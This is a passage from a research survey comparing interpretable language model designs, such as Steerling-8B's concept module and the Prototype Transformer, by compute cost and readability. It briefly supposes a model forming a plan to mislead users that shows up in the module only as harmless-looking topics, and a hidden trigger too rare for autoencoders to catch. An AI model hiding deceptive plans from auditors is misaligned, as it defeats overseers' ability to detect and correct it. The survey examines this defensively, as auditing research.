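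Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by 16 after training, which made each head attend to nearly a single token. The models still worked, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had learned discrete procedures. But the loss rose by 20% with dense mixing, 16% with Kronecker mixing and 27% with independent attention. Because the dense model was about as robust as the Kronecker one, and the model with independent attention was less robust than either, this is not evidence that the restrictions made the models more algorithmic.

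The larger benefits are still only expected. Kerce and Fox argue that isolated heads should make circuits easier to find and interventions more precise, but they did not trace a circuit or test whether any channel has a single meaning. They acknowledge that the design does not directly address superposition. They also expect models to learn readable structure more easily from simple teaching materials than from ordinary web text.

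### The Prototype Transformer

Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, ICML 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels per layer. Each channel has a prototype, a trained vector that determines which tokens use that channel.

A token first divides its writing among the channels according to how closely its vector matches each prototype. Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote, in which older contributions fade. At position i, channel k holds

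mₖ = Σ βₖ^(i−j) wₖ(xⱼ) V(xⱼ) / Σ βₖ^(i−j) wₖ(xⱼ)

where both sums run over earlier positions j. V(xⱼ) is the content that token j writes, wₖ(xⱼ) is the share it sends to channel k, and βₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the channel forgets. Suppose βₖ is 0.5, the token two places back wrote a 1 with a share of 0.8, and the last token wrote a 0 with a share of 0.2. Their weights are 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, so the channel holds 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The current token then reads a mixture of the channels, again according to how well it matches the prototypes.

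The model updates each channel once per token, so the work grows in proportion to the text's length. For 100,000 tokens, a layer makes 3.2 million channel updates, whereas attention would compare about 5 billion pairs of tokens.

The main model has 12 layers and a width of 512, which implies roughly 40 million parameters. It was less capable than a LLaMA-style transformer with the same number of layers and the same width:

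| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and Mamba and DeltaNet are other designs whose compute grows linearly with sequence length. The gap to the transformer is 0.13 nats, a multiplier of about 2 by the simple conversion. A language model that compared pairs of generated texts did rate the Prototype Transformer's higher, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons.

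Yordanov and colleagues report that the design's perplexity was 15.0% higher than the transformer's in small models and 14.3% higher in large ones, and conclude that it keeps pace as models grow. But these percentages amount to a nearly constant gap in nats, so the multiplier rises from about 1.7 for the small models to 2.0 for the large ones by the simple conversion.

Long texts are a more serious problem. When the researchers lengthened the context of their small models from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the transformer's perplexity improved from 62.7 to 61.9, while the Prototype Transformer's worsened from 80.7 to 83.0. Doubling the Prototype Transformer's width reduced the 83.0 to 70.2. The likely cause is limited memory. In the main model, a layer's 32 channels hold 256 numbers each, or 8,192 in total, however long the text is. An ordinary attention layer of the same width stores 8,192 numbers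 for every eight tokens.

### Whether prototypes match concepts

To test readability, Yordanov and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most strongly activated each prototype. It rated how clearly one theme stood out, from 1 to 10, and counted the unrelated themes:

| Unit | Clarity of main theme | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 5.91 | 4.3 |
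| Ordinary attention heads | 5.02 | 5.0 |
| Random sentences | 3.20 | 7.0 |

Some prototypes were very clear, such as one for contractions like "don't" and "can't". But the average prototype had nearly four themes, so most were polysemantic even when judged by their strongest activations, which usually make a unit look more specific than it is. The comparison with autoencoders is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the features with the highest variance or frequency, and frequently active features may be the least specific.

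They also switched prototypes off to see whether they affected related words. Closing the write gate of a "female" prototype cut the probability of "women" by 16.6%, from 3.2% to about 2.7%, in the sentence that had activated the prototype most strongly. In four other sentences, the change ranged from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 3.5%. Results for "New Zealand" were stronger, with an average fall of 10% and a maximum of 21.5%. A prototype associated with COVID appeared in all three models trained from different random seeds, but switching it off sometimes made the word more likely.

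These tests show that some prototypes have recognisable topics and some influence on related words. They provide less evidence about what a channel contains. A prototype determines which tokens write to its channel, but the content is an ordinary dense vector, which ordinary MLP layers then process.

### What small models can show

Results from a small model may not hold even in a slightly larger one. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) restricted the values that attention copies to the range from 0 to 1, so that each could act as a detector for some feature. In a four-layer pilot, the best version combined these detectors with logical operations in every head. At 12 layers and 125 million parameters, that version lost its advantage and performed about as well as an ordinary model. Another version, with simple detectors in every head, had a perplexity of at least 146 on a test of long-range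 dependencies, against 109 for the baseline. Oskin trained each version only once.

The gap in scale to commercial models is much greater. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, about 1,100 times as many as the Dual-Stream model has in total. The Dual-Stream runs took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, about 1/20,000,000 of the 10^25 used in a modern training run. The largest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained took about 5 × 10^19, still only 1/200,000 of a modern run. Kerce and Fox measured the trade-off at only one model size, so their results cannot show whether the multiplier would grow over that range.

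Properties that follow from the architecture hold at larger scales. The contributions of a Backpack's senses add up exactly at any model size, and the Prototype Transformer's memory stays fixed in size however long the text is. These properties don't guarantee that the parts stay readable, however. A Kronecker table for 8 heads has 64 entries, but one for 128 heads would have 16,384, and each layer has two such tables.

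## Concept modules: Steerling-8B

With most of the designs so far, people have to work out after training what each unit means. To build a concept module, developers start from a list of human concepts and train the model to represent them. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is by far the largest test of this idea in a language model. Its module comes after the last layer of an otherwise fairly ordinary transformer, so it adds little compute but explains only the final step of each prediction.

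Guide Labs is commercialising the technology through Clarity, a platform that *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes as an invitation-only research preview. Nearly all the evidence about Steerling-8B comes from the company.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification. One part of the network turns an input into scores for named concepts, and another predicts the answer from those scores alone. For example, a model that identifies birds might first score "red wings" and "curved beak". If the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores, a person can see how much each concept contributed, correct a wrong score and watch the answer change.

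The method needs training data with concept labels, and no list of concepts covers everything a language model has to represent. Later versions for generating text and images therefore added an unlabelled channel for the remaining information. Another problem is concept leakage, where a named concept carries information its name does not describe. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept might also encode gender. The weighted sum would still be exact, but it would mislead anyone reading it.

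### Labelling the training data

Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas to label its training data. A language model gave each of 44 million short passages about 10 to 15 tags. The team sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. Almost all describe content, such as Mediterranean cuisine, while about 80 describe tone and eight relate to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

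Nine people checked the library by looking at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without seeing the concept's name. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

The labels on individual passages are less reliable. A language model rated how well they fitted new text, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant a concept was moderately present. Steerling-8B learns what each concept means from these labels, so systematic errors in them would also affect its concepts.

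The scaling study leaves out the compute used for labelling. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, running the 0.6-billion-parameter labeller over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs. That is only 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs used to train Steerling-8B.

### An exact sum

The concept module takes the transformer's final vector for a token, h, and rewrites it as a sum of three parts:

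h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of 33,732 vectors, one for each Atlas label. The unknown part, û, is a weighted sum of 101,196 more vectors, whose meanings emerge during training. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û. Small networks calculate the weights from h. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

The output layer scores every possible token by taking the dot product of h̄ with that token's output vector. Each score is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. Suppose h is (3, 2) and the output vector for "goal" is (1, 0.5). A known concept, football, has a weight of 0.9 and the vector (2, 1), and an unknown concept has a weight of 0.5 and the vector (1, 2):

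| Part | Weighted vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Football | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
| Unknown concept | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.00 |
| Residual | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.75 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

Removing the football part and leaving the others alone lowers the score for "goal" from 4 to 1.75.

The residual contains everything the concepts miss, so in the finished model the total in the table (h̄) always equals the vector that entered the module (h). Deleting the whole module would therefore leave the output unchanged. A sparse autoencoder has the same property if its reconstruction error is added back. This makes Steerling-8B a borderline case under the survey's test of whether readable parts lie on the critical computation path.

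The main difference from an autoencoder is that the transformer and the module train together. Guide Labs trained the known concepts to match the Atlas labels and penalised overlap between the known and unknown parts. It also randomly dropped some of the residual during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the module that had no residual, so all the information behind a prediction had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the residual. The model without it had a much higher loss throughout. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other model. Guessing would give 25%, so removing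 the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing on this test. The researchers kept the residual for this reason.

This experiment suggests that the module's capability cost is low largely because information can bypass the concepts. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that model was trained with the residual, so the result does not show that a model could learn equally well without one.

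### The scaling study

To measure the capability cost, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because a hidden token provides a natural baseline for measuring how much each word of a prompt matters.

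The researchers trained models of several sizes at four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each. They fitted a simple power law to these losses, then fitted a second formula that included a loss floor. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Model | Exponent | Loss floor in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
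| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They concluded that interpretability imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale. In a summary of the work, Madsen and colleagues describe the two sets of models as having "the same slope and a small constant gap".

However, the slopes differ. The 90% intervals for the exponents with and without concepts do not overlap for either kind of model. The technical report calls the shift in the exponents an "offset", but a difference in exponents means the compute multiplier changes with scale.

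Taken literally, the autoregressive exponents imply that the concept module's compute multiplier falls by about 28% for each tenfold increase in the dense model's compute. A multiplier of 1.3 at 10^20 FLOPs would fall to about 0.25 at 10^25, so adding concepts would save about three quarters of the compute at that scale.

Madsen and colleagues do not claim any such saving. They attribute the steeper slope to the fixed size of the concept library, which burdens small models most. Their formula for training compute shows how quickly this burden shrinks:

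| Parameters without the module | Module's share of total parameters | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

This shrinking overhead could hide a growing penalty from the concept constraint, because the fits cannot separate the two effects. The overhead would also stop shrinking if the library grew with the model. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a million known concepts, stored as they are now, would add about 8 billion parameters to Steerling-8B.

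The range of compute is also narrow. The budgets ran from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs without concepts, a factor of 17, and from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 with them, a factor of 31. The researchers nevertheless describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude. They used higher budgets for the concept models because the module was larger than the smallest transformers. Both sets include budgets of 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, so they can be compared directly there without fitted exponents. The report plots the losses at these budgets but does not convert the gap into a compute multiplier.

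The estimated loss floors are even less reliable. They are about 0.7 nats lower with concepts, even though part of the floor comes from the unpredictability of text, which a concept module cannot remove. For diffusion models, the estimate also depends heavily on how the loss is measured. Four methods applied to the same models without concepts gave floors from 1.9 to 3.4 nats.

The evidence is consistent with a small capability cost, with no sign that the cost grows within the range tested. It does not establish a fixed multiplier, and it is only weak evidence about training runs 100,000 times larger.

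### Extrapolating to 8 billion parameters

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much training compute as the largest budget in the scaling study. Its loss was 2.72 nats. The formula with a loss floor had predicted 2.61, and the simple power law had predicted 2.25.

Madsen and colleagues present the first forecast as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models the same way as ordinary ones. That forecast was much better than the second, but its error of 0.11 nats corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute by the simple conversion, so a considerable capability cost could go unnoticed within it. The error also doesn't measure that cost, because Steerling-8B differed from the small models in its training data and in how tokens were hidden during training.

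An 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way but without concepts would be a direct test. The technical report does not include one, and the largest model it lists for the scaling study has 5 billion parameters. Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without concepts at three sizes, and the benchmark scores almost overlapped. However, each pair shared the same transformer, so the concept models had extra parameters and used more compute per token.

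Some problems in the full run also had not appeared in small experiments. In a 1.5-billion-parameter test, a training schedule that gradually hid more of the text did slightly better than one that hid a random share. In the full run, accuracy on MMLU peaked around the midpoint, when the schedule was hiding about half the tokens, then fell by roughly a quarter. The known and unknown concepts also began to overlap late in training. Another 150 billion tokens of training with a revised method restored the lost accuracy and partly reversed the overlap.

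### Benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models on seven benchmarks, two of which test mathematics:

| Model | Approximate training compute | Average of all seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
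| Gemma 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics scores, which rose sharply after extra training on mathematical text. Its average on the other five tests is the lowest of the seven models.

LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It used about twice the compute and scored 10 points higher. The gap was wider after both models had been trained to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6 and LLaDA scored 54.7 on a different set of six tests. These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but they don't isolate the module's effect, because the models also differ in training data and methods.

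### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues also measured how well the concept module worked. The predictions below come from fitting each measure against training compute in the smaller diffusion models:

| Measure | Better direction | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (error in detecting labelled concepts) | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (overlap between known and unknown parts) | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
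| Concept contribution (share of scores not from the residual) | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (match between concepts' names and the words they promote, from 1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), all four measures improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the known and unknown parts distinct, while more training data brought concepts closer to their names. Guide Labs contrasts these results with the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

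The measures apply only to the module, though, so they do not show whether the layers before it become easier or harder to understand as models grow. Training also directly encouraged improvement on the first three measures.

The low concept loss is also weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in the data used to test the labeller, a detector could score about 0.0023 by giving every concept the same tiny probability. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports in its release announcement is better evidence. It roughly means that, 96% of the time, the model gives a concept a higher score when it is present than when it is absent.

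The favourable result for independence depends on the choice of fit. A formula that treated parameters and training tokens separately matched the small models better, but predicted an independence loss of 0.62, when the actual loss was 1.55. Training the model to follow instructions then raised the loss to 2.86.

The concept contribution of 0.876 combines known and unknown concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people named. Three quarters of the concepts are unknown, and researchers have to interpret these after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters.

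The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the known part adds 3 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution would be 6/7, or 0.86, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score equals the residual's contribution.

### A readable last step

The main objection to this design is that most of the computation happens before the module receives anything, in the transformer's 32 layers of ordinary dense attention and MLPs. A person can see that football raised the score for "goal", but not how the model computed that football was relevant. In a math problem, a list of active topics could leave the reasoning hidden. A plan to mislead a user might form in earlier layers and reach the module only as harmless-looking topics.

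A short forum post about the model's release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer. It tentatively raises a related concern that training the activations to match labels could make a model appear interpretable without the labelled concepts causing its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, because removing a concept's part while keeping the others fixed changes the output. However, that change doesn't show that the concept played any role in the earlier layers.

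Madsen and colleagues accept that most of the model remains opaque. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". They say an explanation should use variables that help produce the output, predict how changing those variables would affect it, and make clear what it leaves unexplained. An exact account of the model's last step can meet these conditions, but they argue that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee explanations that do.

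They also point to steering as evidence that people can control the model through its concepts. To steer Steerling-8B, they add a concept's vector to the token vectors in later layers of the transformer. They tested this on 72 random concepts, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2:

| Model and method | Presence of concept | Quality of text | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training, unsteered | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
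| Before extra training, concept named in prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before extra training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After extra training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly introduced the chosen concepts, but at first it made the writing worse. The method also worked poorly on rarer concepts. In about a third of cases, the module never registered the concept, no matter how strongly the researchers added its vector.

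The extra training included short phases that taught the model to respond to these vectors. In a separate comparison using 10 billion tokens, adding such phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Making the model steerable therefore seems to reduce its capability very little. Even so, the final model balanced concept and quality about as well as the earlier model did when the researchers simply named the concept in the prompt.

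Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable control requires a model designed for it. The steering results do not test this directly, because they do not include an ordinary model steered with vectors found after training. They show that concept vectors can influence text, but not that the same concepts explain the model's output when nobody intervenes.

### CoCoMix and CB-LLMs

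CoCoMix, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, uses concepts earlier in the computation than Steerling-8B, whose concept module feeds only the output layer. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing model. A new model learns to predict them and inserts the predictions among its token vectors, so that later layers can use them. Meta's researchers found that models trained with CoCoMix learned more from each training token than models trained only on next-token prediction, which suggests that concepts can improve capability. However, the inserted vectors require extra computation, and the ordinary token vectors still carry information that bypasses the concepts. People also have to interpret the concepts after training the autoencoder, whereas the known concepts in Steerling-8B have names from the start.

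Concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs) are closer to the original bottleneck design. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 by adding concept layers to existing language models. They used ChatGPT to define concepts for narrow tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of reviews and sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists too narrow for a model trained on web text, code and mathematics. A short list may hold nearly all the information needed to sort news stories, but predicting general text requires much more. Even Steerling-8B's library of 33,732 known concepts and three times as many unknown ones left out enough information that removing the residual noticeably reduced the model's performance.

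## The eight designs on one scale

Steerling-8B makes the last step of each prediction readable and adds about 3% to the compute per token. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers expose whole circuits, but they need at least 100 times as much compute as dense models. Most of the other designs fall between these two.

The table below compares the eight designs with ordinary dense transformers. Where researchers reported only a gap in loss, the compute multiplier comes from the simple conversion, in which a loss 2.5% above the dense model's means about 1.5 times the compute and 8% means about 3.6 times. Some designs have several rows because their variants need different amounts of compute.

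| Design | Largest model (parameters) | Cost as reported | Compute multiplier | Constant with scale? | What becomes readable | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units with LayerNorm | 50 billion | Performs like a model 0.95–1.05 times its size | 0.95–1.05 | Roughly | Some neurons | Blind human ratings |
| Sparse Transformer | Five small layers | MLP 8 times as wide | About 6 | Unknown | MLP neurons | Automated explanations; switching neurons off |
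| Bilinear MLPs and attention | 500 million | 4% more data, 10% more parameters | 1.14 | Unknown | How pairs of inputs affect a layer's output | Attacks designed from the weights of image models |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 1 trillion | Matches dense models that used more compute | 0.05–0.6 | Saving may grow | Which experts process a token | Prompts written from expert descriptions |
| Monet | 4.1 billion | 0.9–1.7 points lower on benchmarks | 1.4–1.6 | May rise | Experts' subjects | Deleting experts |
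| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 286 million | 0.044 bits per byte | 2.3 | May rise | Curves, mostly shared between connections | Matching curves to standard shapes in a smaller version |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | 100–1,000 | Unknown | Circuits for simple tasks | Removing and isolating circuits; predicting errors |
| Codebooks | 410 million | 0.33 nats | Cannot be converted | Unknown | Outputs of attention heads or MLPs | Switching codes on |
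| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion | 6.7 times the tokens, 1.22 times the time per token | 8–13 | Unknown | Inputs to MLP layers | Editing features to change answers |
| Backpack | 350 million | 0.13 nats | 2 | Unknown | Each word's contribution to the prediction | Editing senses |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | 29 million | 2.5% or 8% higher loss | 1.5 or 3.6 | Unknown | Exchanges between attention heads | Deleting streams |
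| Prototype Transformer | 40 million | 0.13 nats | 2 | Seems to rise | Topics of channels | Switching prototypes off |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion | "Small constant gap" | Cannot be converted | Claimed, not shown | Concepts in the last step | Steering with concepts |

The codebook result has no clear multiplier because the researchers adapted existing models instead of training new ones, and because two ways of calculating the multiplier give different results. The 410-million-parameter codebook model performed about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which suggests a multiplier of about 2.6, but the simple conversion gives 8.5.

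Ismail and colleagues describe interpretability in Steerling-8B as "a fixed tax", but calculating its size requires a matching model without the concept module.

Two other rows depend on assumptions. The Sparse Transformer's multiplier applies if the hardware computes every neuron, in which case a layer with an MLP eight times as wide needs about 5.7 times as much compute, including attention. The Dual-Stream figures leave out the effect of separating the two streams, and including it would raise them to about 2.6 and 6.6.

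The evidence for a constant multiplier is strongest for softmax linear units, but their added LayerNorm probably allowed superposition to return. None of the studies shows a constant multiplier for a design that strictly limits superposition.

### Does deeper insight cost more?

Designs that expose more of the computation generally take more compute. Naming the concepts in the last step seems to add little. Making it easier to follow information between words and attention heads takes roughly 1.5 to 4 times the compute, and forcing every MLP input through a sparse set of features takes at least 8 times. Getting circuits small enough to draw takes at least 100 times.

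Several designs break this pattern. Bilinear layers need little extra compute, and researchers can analyse their arithmetic from the weights. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks need more than twice as much compute as ordinary ones, but researchers can learn little from them about what the inputs to their curves mean. Mixtures of experts save compute, yet some concepts are easier to find in their neurons than in those of dense models.

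How strictly a design limits superposition may predict its multiplier better than how much it exposes. Bilinear layers and Steerling-8B's concept module leave the transformer free to store overlapping features. The Sparse Transformer, the ParityTransformer and weight-sparse models all restrict that freedom, and they have three of the four highest multipliers in the table if the figure for the Dual-Stream Transformer's most restricted version includes the full overhead of its streams. This would also explain the low multiplier of bilinear layers, which leave the hard task of finding features to other methods. Pearce and colleagues, for example, used sparse autoencoders to analyse their language models. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks don't fit this pattern, since they do nothing to discourage superposition.

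Differences between baselines account for some of the variation. Bilinear MLPs need about 1.13 times as much compute as SwiGLU, but they outperform ReLU. The ParityTransformer's multiplier rises from 8 to 13 when the dense baseline has a better balance of size and data. Changes of this size could easily reorder the designs with multipliers between 1 and 4, but they could not explain the gap between multipliers of 1.1 and 100. More efficient handling of zeros would not close that gap either, because it would cut a weight-sparse model's main training computation by at most a factor of three.

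Using a mixture of experts as the baseline makes a larger difference. If the mixture needs 0.6 times as much compute as a dense model, a design that needs 8 times as much as the dense model needs about 13 times as much as the mixture. The most favourable estimate for mixtures at 10^20 FLOPs is 0.05 times, which would raise the design's multiplier to 160. This increase would shrink or disappear if developers could combine the interpretable design with experts, as the OpenAI team hopes to do with weight sparsity.

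The effects of scale are harder to separate, because large models are practical to train only with designs that need little extra compute. The three designs with the largest models are mixtures of experts, softmax linear units and Steerling-8B, which all appear to add little compute or save it. Weight-sparse transformers need the most extra compute and exist only as small models, and their training methods are still immature. The table therefore supports three rough groups better than an exact ranking: designs with multipliers near or below 1, designs between about 1.5 and 15, and weight-sparse transformers at 100 or more.

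### Random networks and random features

Unlike the multipliers, the gains in readability don't share a unit. Many of the studies rely on scores for automated explanations, and a high score could reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the network learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the random copies' features scored nearly as well as the trained models' features, and the gap was narrower in larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which destroyed the link between words and activations.

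A likely explanation is that most words are rare, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure in text for an autoencoder to find features that respond to particular words. Such features are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random copies they stayed tied to one or a few. The standard scores mostly did not reflect this difference.

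Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder on automated explanations (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). Three of these researchers also developed the Sparse Transformer.

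That version could still learn a lot, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Stricter versions did worse on some tests. An autoencoder with directions fixed at random explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. When the researchers fixed the patterns that determine when features activate, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. The metrics can therefore detect some failures, but a high score is weak evidence that the model uses those features.

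The ParityTransformer's directions are also fixed and close to random. The results support its developers' assumption that a model can have describable features without learning their directions, but they make the ParityTransformer's explanation score less informative. An untrained copy would be a useful control, as one was for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.

### Why causal tests are stronger

A description of when a feature is active can be accurate even if the model never uses the feature. A causal test changes the feature and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The ParityTransformer avoids part of this problem because its MLPs take only its features as input, but the features' labels could still misdescribe how the MLPs use them.

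Some causal tests are also easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues used one called RAVEL, in which the goal might be to make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that its people speak French. An optimiser chooses which feature values to copy from a word such as "Tokyo". The autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and the fully trained one scored 0.72. The optimiser may be able to find a useful combination in almost any large set of directions, even if the individual features have no meaning.

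In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in circuits. Their 67-million-parameter model gave "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". They divided the model's weights into small pieces and searched for the ones responsible for this prediction. With only six pieces switched on, the probability rose to 90%. One pathway carried information that the princess was female, and another reflected that "lost" often comes before a pronoun.

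This explanation is incomplete. When the researchers let an optimiser partly switch on the pieces assumed to be irrelevant, in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. The six pieces could produce the right answer, but they could not suppress other pathways that favoured different words. A circuit chosen to resist such attacks had 150 pieces, not all of which the researchers tried to explain, and the probability still fell to 44%.

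Circuits that pass ordinary ablation tests, including those in weight-sparse models, could have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did not search for the worst combination of other parts when they tested their circuits. Their bracket circuit has stronger support because they used it to predict the full model's errors. The bilinear image classifiers passed a similar test when researchers designed successful attacks from the weights alone.

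### A dense model with post-hoc tools

The alternative to all these designs is to train an ordinary dense model and study it with post-hoc tools, which take relatively little compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip to train an autoencoder for one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Covering all 26 layers at that rate would take 312 chip-hours. Even if the chip ran at full speed, that would be roughly 1% of the compute used to train the model.

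Attribution graphs use such tools to trace individual predictions. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to several later ones. For each prompt, a graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Unlike weight-sparse circuits, these graphs work on production models and cover many behaviours.

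According to Gao and colleagues, the method does not fully explain why attention heads focus on particular words. Later work traced the causes in some cases, but the results were seldom simple because several heads often share a computation. The connections between features are also too noisy to read across all text, so researchers must make a new graph for each prompt. An auditor could understand many examples this way and still miss a behaviour that appears only in an untested situation.

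Bushnaq and colleagues address some of these problems by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. Their method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing another. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. During training, an optimiser searches for combinations of the other pieces that change the model's output, and the method adjusts the decomposition to reduce their effect.

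The decomposition split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, and an average of 205 mattered for any given token. It covered attention as well as MLPs, and included a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent words across several heads. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders split their features further as their dictionaries grew. The researchers edited one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* notes that ordinary fine-tuning still performed better, and that the decomposition method will probably need changes to work on larger models.

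The decomposition is also incomplete. Its error can be expressed as pretraining compute recovered, the share of its training the original model needed to perform as well as the reconstruction. This share was 8% to 27% when the researchers removed or weakened pieces that should not matter. For comparison, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave 10%.

If a developer ran these reconstructions in place of the original models, the multipliers would be about 4 to 12, similar to the ParityTransformer's. They could be higher, because a model partway through training usually performs worse than one that finished a shorter run. But with a post-hoc tool, the developer can keep running the original model for users, although the auditor gets only an incomplete explanation of it. Users of a readable design get a weaker or more expensive model so that the auditor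 can study the parts it actually uses.

Those missing parts matter most when an auditor is looking for something rare. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones, even though they reconstructed the data fairly well. The fourth recovered 43%. A hidden trigger in a language model might also be rare enough for an autoencoder to miss.

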